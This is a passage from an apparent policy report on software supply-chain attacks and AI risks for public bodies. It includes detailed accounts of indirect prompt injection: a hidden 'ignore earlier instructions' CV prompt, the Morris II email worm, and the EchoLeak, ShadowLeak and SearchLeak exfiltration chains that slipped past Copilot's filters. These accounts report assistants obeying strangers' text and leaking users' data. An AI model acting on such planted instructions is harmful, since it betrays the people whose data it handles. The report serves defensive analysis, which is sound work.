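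Most of the 18,000 therefore had a backdoor that nobody used, but they could not know that without investigating. Several agencies found this difficult because they had not kept enough records of network activity. For a small public body, the most likely consequence of such an attack is having to investigate whether anyone got in.

### Log4Shell

The vulnerability in Log4j came from a feature its maintainers had accepted, not from tampering. Log4j is a free component that keeps a record, or log, of what happens in Java programs, and a small group of volunteers maintains it for the non-profit Apache Software Foundation. In 2013 they accepted a feature from a member of the public that let Log4j act on certain commands in the text it recorded, including a command to fetch something from another computer. An attacker could therefore type a line of text into a website's search box and, when Log4j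 recorded it, make the server download and run a malicious program. As in SQL injection, the software treated a stranger's text as an instruction.

The flaw, known as Log4Shell, went unreported for eight years. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a US panel of government and industry experts, describes what happened next. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. Apache's volunteers develop software in public, so anyone could see their fix before most users could install it. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured picture of a working exploit, and Apache rushed out the update the next day. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from a test version of the fix, but could not confirm this. Within five days of the disclosure, the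 internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw.

System owners now had to find every copy of Log4j. Apache had no list of users, and developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, so an organisation could depend on it without knowing it. Many organisations had to wait for their own suppliers to investigate. Researchers then found more flaws, and Apache issued three further updates before the end of December. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks, about 18 years of full-time work for one person.

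By July 2022 the Board knew that attackers had used Log4Shell for ransomware attacks and to steal computing power for mining cryptocurrency, but it knew of no significant Log4Shell attack on critical infrastructure. Attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, which the huge repair effort may partly explain. The Board warned that the true number of attacks could be higher, because many organisations did not record them and nobody collected reports centrally. It expected vulnerable copies of the software to remain in use for a decade or more.

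### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in almost every version of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. For years one programmer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. The following year, several accounts with little or no other history complained about the project's slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Collin replied that it was an unpaid hobby project. Jia Tan gradually took over much of the work, including publishing new versions.

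In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ with a backdoor. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like damaged samples for testing the compression. The instruction that activated it was in the package that Linux distributors downloaded, but not in the public source code that other volunteers would read. Of the four cases, this comes closest to Thompson's, although the backdoor could not reproduce itself. On versions of Linux where the program that handles remote logins loads part of XZ, the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the server without an account.

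Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident while measuring a database's performance. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than they should. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the release. The backdoor had reached test and fast-moving versions of Linux, but not the stable versions that most servers run. There is no known victim, so the attack belongs at the third stage. Distributors had to withdraw the affected versions and check their systems, but the backdoor could have done far more harm.

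The attacker worked for more than two years and apparently gained nothing, and this patience led many researchers to suspect a state. In the profit model, F was very high, but so was N. Winning over one tired volunteer was still probably easier than breaking into each of the organisations that relied on Collin's work. The Cyber Safety Review Board had already found a similar weakness at Log4j. It concluded that a reviewer with the right security experience could have caught the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers had no such person.

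### Where AI resembles ordinary software

AI developers also build on shared components, including models that others have trained, often downloaded from public collections, and open-source software, some of which depends on very few maintainers. Smith and Ingram recount how an attacker exploited this reliance in late 2022 through PyTorch, a framework for building and training models. PyTorch's test versions needed a component called torchtriton, which PyTorch supplied from its own site. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public index for Python software, and the installation program gave the public index priority. Developers who tried to install the real component got the malicious one, which copied files from their home directories and sent them elsewhere.

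As with M.E.Doc, the victims followed the normal procedure for installing software. Attackers also relied on trust in routine software distribution when they later compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and LiteLLM, an AI gateway that passes traffic between applications and models. These cases support the NCSC's view that most recent "AI supply chain attacks" have been conventional. A public body can therefore apply much of what it learned from SolarWinds and XZ without specialist knowledge of AI.

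If anything, inventories are worse for AI. Kate of the NCSC told Powell that there is no global consensus on how to record, verify and share information about where AI systems and their parts come from. A council that buys case-management software may not know which language model writes the summaries, or whether the supplier has changed it since the contract began. If researchers found a serious fault in that model, the council might not know it was affected, just as many organisations did not know whether their systems contained Log4j in December 2021.

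### Where the comparison fails

Once investigators found the suspicious part of M.E.Doc, they could read what it did. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of stored numbers, and nobody can yet read them and reliably list everything the model will do. Thompson's \v is a small version of the same problem, because the binary contained something that the source code no longer recorded. Almost all of a model's behaviour is likewise missing from its source code.

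Reading the training data would not settle the matter either, because there is far too much of it. A poisoned example can also look harmless by itself, which is one reason a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests. Wheeler's check doesn't work for training because it needs a process that gives the same result each time. Training usually involves random choices, so two untampered runs on the same data can produce different numbers. Both methods also require all the training data, which few developers publish.

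The data that matters also keeps arriving after a council buys an AI assistant. Every resident who emails the council becomes a kind of supplier to the assistant, and no software buyer would vet that many suppliers.

Prompt injection is also harder to repair. Apache could stop Log4j from acting on commands in the text it recorded, and users lost little because they only wanted it to record text. A language model has to respond to instructions in text to be useful, so developers can't fix prompt injection the same way. They can train a model to resist known attacks, which lowers the chance that an attack succeeds (p), but not to zero. Switching to another model may not help, because the new one will probably have the same general weakness. The council may have to restrict what the assistant can do, and so lose some of the benefit it paid for.

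But some AI faults are much easier to fix than Log4Shell. If Log4j had been a hosted service like ChatGPT Agent, its owner could have repaired it for everyone at once, and the US department would have spent few of those 33,000 hours. A council that uses hosted AI is also unlikely to have a forgotten copy running for ten years.

The same arrangement would help an intruder who took control of the host. M.E.Doc's customers had to install an update before it could harm them, so some who delayed may have escaped. Customers of a hosted model often cannot delay a change and may not know one has happened. They also have much less to examine. ESET compared clean and tampered copies of M.E.Doc's code, and Freund could analyze XZ on his own computer. Someone who suspects a hosted model can test its answers but has to rely on the supplier for almost everything else.

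### Whether a bill of materials would have helped

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets, ideally with their versions and origins. None of the four attacks involved a model or a dataset, so those entries would have made no difference. The software entries would have helped in some cases, mostly after the attack was discovered.

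| Case | Could a list have prevented it? | Use after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | No. The list would have shown a genuine product from the expected vendor | Slight. It could identify machines to isolate, but the malware spread within hours |
| SolarWinds | No. The backdoor was inside a genuine Orion file | Moderate. It could show who had the affected versions, but not whom the attackers had chosen |
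| Log4Shell | No. Nobody had reported the flaw | Large in principle. It could show which products contained Log4j |
| XZ Utils | No. The malicious version came from an authorised maintainer | Moderate. It could quickly find the affected versions |

The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used component lists, and heard of none that had found Log4j that way, even though Log4Shell seems to be the case the lists suit best. The lists often lacked version numbers and described the same component differently, so software could not search them reliably. The Board recommended better standards and tools. Lists for AI are further behind, because there is no agreement yet even on what they should record.

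Even a complete list of software components can give false reassurance. An entry for XZ would have given its name and version, but not shown that one exhausted volunteer had handed much of the control to a stranger. In the PyTorch case, a list of names would have included torchtriton whether the developer had the real package or the malicious one. The list would have needed to record where the package came from and its cryptographic fingerprint to tell them apart. A fingerprint would not have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because the vendor had released the tampered file.

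The same precaution works for an AI model file that a public body downloads and keeps. It can show that the file is the one the developer published, but not that the developer trained the model on clean data. With a hosted model, there is usually no file to fingerprint. The customer can record only the supplier, the exact version and the dates of use, and the version is useful only if the supplier agrees not to change the model without changing its name.

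## Why one flaw can affect many public bodies at once

Many public bodies use the same supplier, so a flaw in one product can expose all of them. An attacker who has got into one can try the same method on the rest with little extra effort. Planted instructions are only text, so attacking another council takes no more work than sending another email. Researchers have built a test worm, Morris II, that makes AI email assistants spread the malicious text themselves.

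In the earlier profit model, the attack cost £50,000 to build. If 200 councils each ran a different assistant that needed its own attack, a criminal would have to spend £10 million to target them all. If they all ran the same assistant, the criminal could reuse one attack, at a cost of £250 per council.

### How widely governments use AI

The most quoted American figure comes from *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025) by NASCIO, which represents the chief information officers (CIOs) of US states and territories. Of the 51 CIOs who answered in summer 2025, 82% said employees in their own organisation used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. The question covered only the CIO's office, and a CIO could say yes if just some of the staff there used it, so the figure does not show what share of all state employees use it. Much of the work was also tentative, with 90% of the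 CIOs reporting pilot projects but only 25% reporting dedicated funding.

Some states have since deployed AI much more widely. New York, for example, announced in April 2026 that it would extend an assistant built on Google's Gemini from 1,200 staff to its whole workforce of more than 100,000 (Sofi, 2026, *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance*).

US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in their published annual inventory for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase from 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69% because it starts from a higher 2024 total. Generative AI grew faster. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 32 uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024.

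These totals are a poor guide to how many people use AI. Nearly 60% of the 2025 entries with a stated status were pilots or at an earlier stage. But the White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2025) lets agencies group their uses of off-the-shelf products, so an assistant that thousands of employees have may barely show up. The inventory also leaves out the Pentagon, which has made Gemini available to more than three million people, according to *Google Public Sector Survey Highlights AI Usage, Barriers Across Federal Agencies* (Jamison, 2026).

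The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial with 20,000 staff across government in the last three months of 2024. The tax authority HMRC alone is now giving out 29,000 Copilot licences, and in April 2026 it was preparing to switch on agents, according to Horton's *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* (2026). The health service's rollout is far larger, covering 505,000 staff. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* set October 2026 as the target for completing it, with each NHS trust typically starting on about 2,000 licences.

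Figures for infrastructure operators are much weaker. US agencies had to assess the AI risks in each critical sector by January 2024, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that every assessment identified uses of AI, such as monitoring and surveillance. This shows that AI is used in every sector, but not how many power or water companies depend on it.

### How many rely on the same suppliers

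HMRC, the English health service and the councils described earlier all use Copilot as their assistant. Abu Dhabi Government (2026) has made it the standard for its staff, with 35,000 licences. It is also the most common product in the US federal inventory, with 102 entries, while Anthropic's Claude has 25. The Trump administration later ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the company fell out with the Pentagon. The dispute disrupted every agency that had chosen that supplier, even though no attacker was involved.

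Concentration is greater in the cloud services these products run on. The Next Web's *Britain's public sector runs on US cloud* (2026) reports that 95% of the UK public sector depends on large American cloud companies, or 99% including software hosted on their services. *Introducing the Cloud Challenge Book 2026* (2026) notes that the government designated data centres and cloud as critical national infrastructure in 2024. CFOtech UK reports research by the Cyber Monitoring Centre showing that 80% of UK organisations that use the cloud depend on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The sample covers businesses in general, so the share among infrastructure operators could differ.

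Computer Weekly's *Data dive* examined the email and internet address records of 19 government departments and 10 councils. It found 466 connections to Microsoft, 264 to Google and 137 to Amazon, together about 31% of the total. Roughly two-thirds led to infrastructure that was run by the government or local to it. Counting connections can understate dependence, though, because one connection may carry all of a department's email. Computer Weekly also points out that the big suppliers often do different jobs, so using several doesn't necessarily provide a backup. If one company filters a council's email and another stores it, the council loses its email when either fails.

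Public bodies can also share a component without choosing it or knowing about it. For example, *Three's a Crowd*, by the cloud security company Wiz, estimates that LiteLLM, the AI gateway mentioned earlier, is present in 36% of cloud environments. The figure comes from Wiz's own data, which may not represent public bodies, and LiteLLM can be present without an organisation relying on it or outsiders being able to reach it. Even if the share among public bodies were only a third as high, one flaw could affect about one in eight of them.

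According to another Wiz figure, reported by Techzine, at least 80% of cloud environments contain an MCP server, a program that connects AI models to tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. This figure sounds more alarming than the previous one but probably matters less, because many developers write these servers and organisations can share the standard without sharing any code. A flaw in one server would affect only that server's users, unless the flaw was in the standard or in a widely used software library.

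### What the tools can reach

How much an attacker gains from each body depends on what its AI tools can open. According to the UK trial's findings, Copilot's searches can turn up files that the user should never have been able to open. Suppose a council has accidentally left a folder of disciplinary records open to all staff. Nobody may notice for years, because nobody knows where to look. An assistant that searches everything can find the folder in seconds, and so can an attacker who has taken control of the assistant with a planted email.

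Most organisations in the trial stopped the assistant from using the internet when it wrote its answers. This keeps out instructions planted on web pages, but not those in emails or shared documents.

LiteLLM, an AI gateway, can hold the access keys for more than 100 model providers and can also reach an organisation's internal tools, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Flaws Show Why AI Gateways Need Tier-1 Security* (2026). Someone who breaks into it may therefore get the keys to every AI service the organisation uses, without attacking any of the models.

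### The arithmetic of shared failure

If 200 public bodies each have a 1% chance of an attacker compromising their AI system in a given year, an average of two will be compromised per year. That average is the same whether they use 200 unrelated systems or share one, but the range of likely outcomes is different. With unrelated systems, attackers will usually compromise only a few bodies in a year. With a shared system, where one compromise affects every body, there is a 99% chance that none are compromised and a 1% chance that all 200 are.

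If 200 independent systems each have a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that none is compromised is 0.99^200, or about 13%. At least one is compromised in about 87% of years, but the chance that all 200 are compromised in the same year is practically zero. If all 200 instead depend on one component and are compromised whenever it is, there is a 1% chance each year that they all are and a 99% chance that none is.

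Real cases usually lie in between. The bodies may share a flawed product, but some will have patched it, turned off the relevant feature or never received the malicious email. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance each year of finding a usable flaw in the product, and each body then has a 10% chance of being compromised. The average is still two bodies a year, but it comes from about 20 being compromised in one year out of ten and none in the other nine.

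| Arrangement | Average number that fall | Chance that at least one falls | Chance that ten or more fall | Chance that all fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 independent systems | 2 | 87% | About 1 in 25,000 | Practically zero |
| Shared flaw that reaches one body in ten | 2 | 10% | Just under 10% | Practically zero |
| One component that takes all 200 with it | 2 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The number of public bodies that fail at the same time matters because they all rely on the same limited help. A national response team that can assist five councils at a time will usually cope when failures are independent, but it would not cope if 20 councils failed in the same week and all needed the same contractors.

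Sharing a component also makes a long period without a compromise misleading. If many public bodies used independent systems, each with a 1% annual risk, they would almost never go ten years without a compromise, so such a run would be strong evidence that the true risk was lower. When they all rely on one shared component with that same 1% risk, there is a 90% chance of ten years without a compromise.

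The example assumes a fixed 1% chance of compromise, but that chance may rise as more bodies adopt the same product, because attackers have more reason to target a component that many bodies share.

### The CrowdStrike outage

An accident in 2024 showed how far a fault at one supplier can reach. On 19 July the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. The update made Falcon read beyond the end of a block of memory. Because Falcon runs in the most privileged part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

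CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations the public depends on. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, emergency call centres in several US states had trouble taking calls, and most GP practices in England had problems with the system they used for appointments and patient records.

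CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update in little over an hour, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix the others. Much of the repair fell to customers' own staff, who had to start many of the machines in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Encrypted machines needed a recovery key first. Customers took about ten days to get 99% of their Windows machines back online.

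The outage is better evidence of how widely one failure can spread than of how much harm an AI failure would cause. If Copilot stopped working, a council's computers would still run and its staff could write letters without it. But instead of causing a crash, an attacker who controlled a trusted update could use it to steal data quietly, as the SolarWinds intruders did.

*The State as Tenant* (Commuri, 2026) argues that the link between cloud market concentration and outage severity is structural rather than coincidental, and that the resulting exposure is almost entirely uninsured. If so, the public would bear most of the cost when a shared service failed.

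### What slows public bodies down

In the middle row of the table, the number of victims depends largely on how quickly each body can find and fix the shared product. Many would struggle to do this quickly. *Government cyber resilience* (2025), by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found that departments had at least 228 "legacy" systems in March 2024, and that the government did not know how vulnerable they were to attack. Computing's *UK ‘falling significantly behind’ cybersecurity goals, NAO* adds that 63 of these had the highest risk rating. In 2019 the government spent £4.7 billion on IT, nearly half of it on keeping old systems running.

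Newer systems had problems too. Independent assessors examined 58 critical systems in 2024 and found significant gaps in their resilience, according to the National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. Departments also kept poor track of their equipment and software, which is a particular problem when a shared component fails, as many organisations found with Log4j.

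The UK government has too few cyber security staff. In 2023–24, one in three of its cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff, and in several departments more than half were vacant. ITPro's *NAO warns that UK government doesn't know how vulnerable its IT systems* reports that 70% of the security architects in post, who design secure systems, were temporary. These figures are more than two years old and may not reflect current staffing.

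In the United States, smaller public bodies tend to have even fewer resources, according to StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026). MeriTalk's *Survey Finds AI Governance Gaps Across Federal, State, and Local Governments* covers 810 public-sector IT staff in the US and UK. Among federal respondents, 43% said their organisation had formal AI rules and actively enforced them, compared with 19% in state and local government. Across the whole sample, 35% said they were loosening security or compliance restrictions to give staff access to AI. SolarWinds, which sells monitoring software, paid for the survey and has a commercial interest in showing such gaps, but the difference between large and small bodies fits the other evidence.

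Procurement makes it hard to leave a supplier after something goes wrong. In March 2026, Amazon was the only bidder for a ten-year, £472 million HMRC cloud contract, which MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited as an example of weak competition, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* (2026). In the US, Brookings found that contractors had helped to build 72% of the fully deployed federal AI systems whose developers were known. Federal security approval rests on an assessment of the product at one point in time, and a major change typically requires a new assessment. This process suits software that changes once a year better than a model that its supplier replaces every few months.

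Efforts to speed up government purchasing may concentrate it on fewer products. One US programme negotiates prices centrally so that agencies don't each have to arrange the same contract. This saves small agencies a lot of work, but gives them a reason to choose the same products as other agencies.

### What official risk assessments leave out

Governments can't prepare well for shared failures if they haven't measured the risk. In December 2024 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the 17 AI risk assessments that federal agencies had written for critical infrastructure, covering 16 sectors and one subsector. None measured both how much harm an event would cause and how likely it was, so the agencies could not match their proposed protections to the most serious risks. The agencies had only 90 days to do the work, and the Department of Homeland Security's guidance left out some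 of what they needed to cover.

The department issued a new template in August 2024 that filled some of the gaps but did not fully address likelihood. It accepted GAO's recommendation to correct this quickly, but as of September 2025 GAO had not confirmed any action. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order requiring the annual assessments.

Better scores for each operator would not solve the whole problem. In the example of 200 bodies, each would correctly report a 1% risk whether or not it shared a component with the others. Only someone who checked which products were shared across the sector could tell the difference.

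### The case for a central supplier

Sharing a supplier can still be the safer choice. A large supplier can afford specialists that a small council cannot. It can also spot an attack on one customer and block it for the rest, and repair a hosted product for everybody at once, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. Some US states are applying the same reasoning to security. In Deloitte's *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026), about a fifth of state security chiefs said their states were moving towards extending central protection to local governments, schools and other bodies. The states have reason to do so, since 63% of the chiefs were "not very confident" that local governments and public universities could protect their data, up from 35% in 2022.

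Owen Sayers, a security consultant who has worked on national policing systems, told Computer Weekly that separate local services were less efficient but "intrinsically resilient", because no single failure could stop them all.

The disagreement is over how harm grows as more bodies fail together. Stealing residents' records from 200 councils does roughly 200 times as much harm as stealing them from one, so a shared supplier is better if it is even slightly safer than the separate systems. Hospitals are different because when one closes its emergency department, neighbouring hospitals can take its patients, unless theirs have closed too.

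Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of bodies that fail, so that ten failing together do 100 times the harm of one. If 200 bodies use independent systems, each with a 1% chance of failing, the average harm is about 6 units, where one unit is the harm from a single body failing. If they all depend on one shared component with the same 1% risk, the average is 400 units, because there is a 1% chance that all 200 fail together and cause 40,000 units of harm. The shared supplier would need to cut its risk from 1% to about 0.015%, a 67-fold reduction, to match the separate systems.

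Central suppliers compare more favourably if separate systems are worse than the example assumes, and the National Audit Office's findings suggest that many are. Councils could reasonably share a drafting assistant, while neighbouring hospitals or water companies kept some way of working that did not depend on the same supplier.

Suppliers can also limit how many customers a single mistake reaches. After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike began releasing this type of update in stages and gave customers more control over when to accept it. If a supplier sent each update to 2% of its customers first, a fault that crashed computers immediately would hit four of the 200 bodies instead of all of them. But a patient attacker could get round this. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed dormant for two weeks, so a staged release would have caught it only if the supplier had waited that long and known what to look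 for.

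## Instructions hidden in emails, documents and web pages

Even a supplier that tests and stages every update can't control what strangers write to its customers. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in text that an AI system will read. They need no account on that system and often no programming skill.

### One stream of text

When a council officer asks an assistant to summarise a resident's complaint, the software around the model builds a prompt. It joins the supplier's standing instructions, the officer's request, the resident's email and any files the search found into one long sequence of tokens. The model then calculates, for every token in its vocabulary,

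P(next token | all the tokens so far)

and the software picks a likely one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The supplier's rules and the resident's complaint go through the same arithmetic, and any part of either can change what comes next.

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection because the database fixes the structure of a command before it handles the visitor's text. If someone enters a piece of SQL as a surname, the database stores it as text and doesn't run it. An LLM has no step that fixes the command before it processes the text, so developers have nowhere to put an equivalent barrier.

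David C made this argument for the NCSC in December 2025, after noticing that many security professionals assumed the two attacks were alike. In the article's example, a recruiter uses an LLM to score whether each CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text instructing the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model also receives the hidden text and may act on it.

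*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists low-impact cases already seen in practice, including "hire me" prompts in CVs and hidden text in academic papers meant to get praise from AI reviewers.

Developers can train a model to give their instructions priority, mark outside content as data, or run a separate detector over it. All of these help, but the marks are themselves tokens, and training makes the intended behaviour likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose a model ignores 99% of planted instructions. An attacker who sends 100 differently worded emails has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that at least one works, if the attempts are independent. The same attacker could make a million attempts against a parameterised query and never succeed. Blocking known phrases is even weaker than these defences, because attackers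 can reword them in endless ways.

The problem would remain even if models understood text better. A resident's email may legitimately contain a request, such as a change of address, and an officer may want the assistant to follow the steps in an attached guide. Whether a sentence counts as an instruction depends on who wrote it and what that person is entitled to ask for, which can't be determined from the words alone.

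For this reason David C prefers to describe an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who doesn't have them. Programmers can usually fix this in ordinary software. He thinks that with an LLM they can only make the trick less likely to work and limit the damage when it does, and that some uses may be too risky to go ahead. This judgement is about current models and doesn't rule out a better design in future.

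### From a name to a test worm

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Early examples mostly involved a user typing instructions into a chatbot to change its task or make it reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The victim was usually the chatbot's owner, and the damage was mostly embarrassment.

In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that the attacker and the user could be different people. They hid text in a web page and had Microsoft's Bing Chat read it while helping a user, and the chatbot followed the page's instructions instead of its own rules. They also listed possible uses of the attack, including stealing data and spreading from one system to another. Because Bing Chat was a released product, the indirect form had reached the third stage on the five-stage scale within about a year of getting its name, although nobody had yet used it to take an organisation's files.

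Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built the spreading version in 2024 and called it Morris II, after a worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988. They set up email assistants that stored incoming messages and searched them when drafting replies. The attack began with an email containing a prompt written to make the model copy it into its output. When an assistant retrieved that email to help answer another, its reply included the prompt and personal details from the mailbox. The recipient's assistant stored the reply and could then spread the prompt in the same way. The attack worked with models from Google and OpenAI, but in assistants the researchers had built themselves, so Morris II belongs at the second stage.

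Such a worm would keep spreading only if each infected assistant infected more than one other on average. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) works through an invented network with two types of agent. Within each type, an infected agent passes the prompt to fewer than one other on average, so neither type could sustain a worm alone. Infections that cross between the types raise the overall rate to 1.092, so 100 infections lead to about 109 in the next round and 119 in the one after. Isolating the agents from outside messages and controlling what they store lowers the rate to 0.381, so 100 infections lead to about 38 and then about 15.

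A council and its contractors, whose assistants handle each other's mail all day, could resemble that mixed network. But the numbers are illustrative, and Matsuoka warns against treating a laboratory worm as evidence of one spreading on the public internet. He mainly examines a larger attack, in which a hidden rule stays inactive in many agents until a later message triggers it. He found no public case of the whole sequence in evidence up to 5 August 2026, although researchers or attackers had demonstrated each part separately.

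### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built EchoLeak, a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that HMRC and the English health service have since adopted widely. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack worked.

The attacker sends an employee one email that contains instructions for Copilot but no malicious attachment. Later the employee asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with other relevant material. The instructions lead Copilot to put the most sensitive details it has found into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tries to load the image, which sends the whole address, including the stolen details, to a server the attacker controls.

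Several barriers should have stopped this.

| Barrier | What it should have done | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection detector | Spot instructions to the assistant in incoming mail | The email looked like a normal business request to a human reader |
| Separation of outside mail from internal files | Keep a stranger's text away from work on confidential documents | Copilot put both in the same prompt |
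| Link filter | Remove links to outside websites from answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link |
| List of approved sites | Stop the employee's software from loading images from unknown servers | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |
| The employee's own judgement | Notice that something was wrong | Copilot left the email out of its answer, and the leak looked like a broken image |

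The attack was "zero-click" because the image loaded automatically, whereas the employee would have had to click an ordinary link. The employee still had to ask Copilot something that brought up the email, so EchoLeak might have taken a long time to work in an organisation where few people used the assistant.

Aim's researchers studied the barriers one at a time until they had a way past each of them, and the finished attack could then be expected to work on other customers with the same set-up. The layers of defence therefore gave less protection than they would against random attempts, where four independent barriers that each stopped 90% would let through only one attempt in 10,000. In the profit formula, the layers raised F, the cost of building the attack, far more than they lowered p for each later victim.

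Only some of the failures involved AI. The link filter and the list of approved sites are ordinary web security, which Microsoft could repair by ordinary means. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published the details on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. The fix came about four months after Aim's report, whereas OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in one business day.

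Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak against customers, and no victim is known, so it remains at the third stage. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but "real-world" refers to the product, which was in wide use.

### The same weakness in later products

ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware made public in September 2025, was a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. It affected people who had connected the agent to their Gmail account. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, whereas EchoLeak's final step took place in the victim's own software. Even a public body that monitored its own network closely would therefore not have seen the data leave. OpenAI had fixed the flaw before Radware described it.

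*Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a later variant called ZombieAgent, which leaked data one character at a time. It had ChatGPT open web addresses that the attacker had prepared, one for each letter and digit. It could also leave instructions in ChatGPT's memory that would affect later conversations.

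The Reprompt attack affected the consumer version of Copilot but not Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim had to click a genuine Microsoft link containing an instruction for Copilot. Copilot's protection against leaks applied only the first time it carried out a request, so the researchers told it to carry out each request twice.

In June 2026 the business version had another serious flaw, SearchLeak, which researchers at the security company Varonis discovered. RBC-Ukraine's *Помилка Microsoft змусила Copilot довіряти хакерам* describes the attack, which also began with one click on a link. Microsoft's software converted Copilot's answers to harmless plain text, but only after the raw version had appeared briefly in the browser, which gave the browser time to request an image. Copilot blocked direct requests to unknown sites, so the request went through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which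 was on the approved list. A year earlier, EchoLeak had used Teams for the same purpose.

Microsoft has also fixed SearchLeak and CoSnitch. CoSnitch is another chain of Copilot flaws found by Varonis, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported it in August. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, called ReLeak.

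Headlines about these flaws can mislead readers about whether anyone was harmed. The title of Okemwa (2026), *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, refers to attackers, but the article covers SearchLeak, which was the work of researchers. The fixes are also less reassuring than public bodies might hope. Each one blocked a particular way for data to leave, but the model would still act on a stranger's text, so the next team found another.

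### What people have planted on the web

Emails are private, so only mail companies can count the malicious ones. Public web pages are easier to search. Google researchers searched several editions of Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the first matches were articles about the technique. The researchers then used Gemini to judge whether the text fitted the rest of the page, and checked the results by hand.

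Most of the remaining prompts were pranks, requests to improve AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or text meant to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. A few prompts aimed to steal data, and others to delete the files on a user's machine, but they were crude. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, but it found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025.

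Google does not give the starting number needed to interpret that percentage, but a separate study gives a rough idea of the scale. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, some 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 suspicious phrases. They added results from two services that scan computers connected to the internet, then reviewed all 31,206 matches. About half, 15,387, were real attempts to instruct an AI system.

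In the Common Crawl part, these appeared on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight in every million. Those pages came from only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (servers or sites) in the sample.

| Purpose | Cases in the full set |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system or spoiling its output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Replacing the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
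| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Some cases have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Forty-eight of the promotions praised job candidates, much like the NCSC's example. Nine of the 13 data thefts targeted the system's hidden instructions, and four targeted secrets such as passwords.

In the full set, site operators had placed 78% of the prompts, often in technical parts of the page that browsers don't display. Khodayari and colleagues see this mainly as a conflict between people who publish material and companies that collect it automatically. A website owner who tries to make a data-gathering program return random numbers may annoy AI developers but poses little threat to a council.

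Many of the prompts were also copies, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the cases and the most common appearing 3,504 times. Copying keeps F low, but it also makes the prompts easier to detect. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained a prompt at that time.

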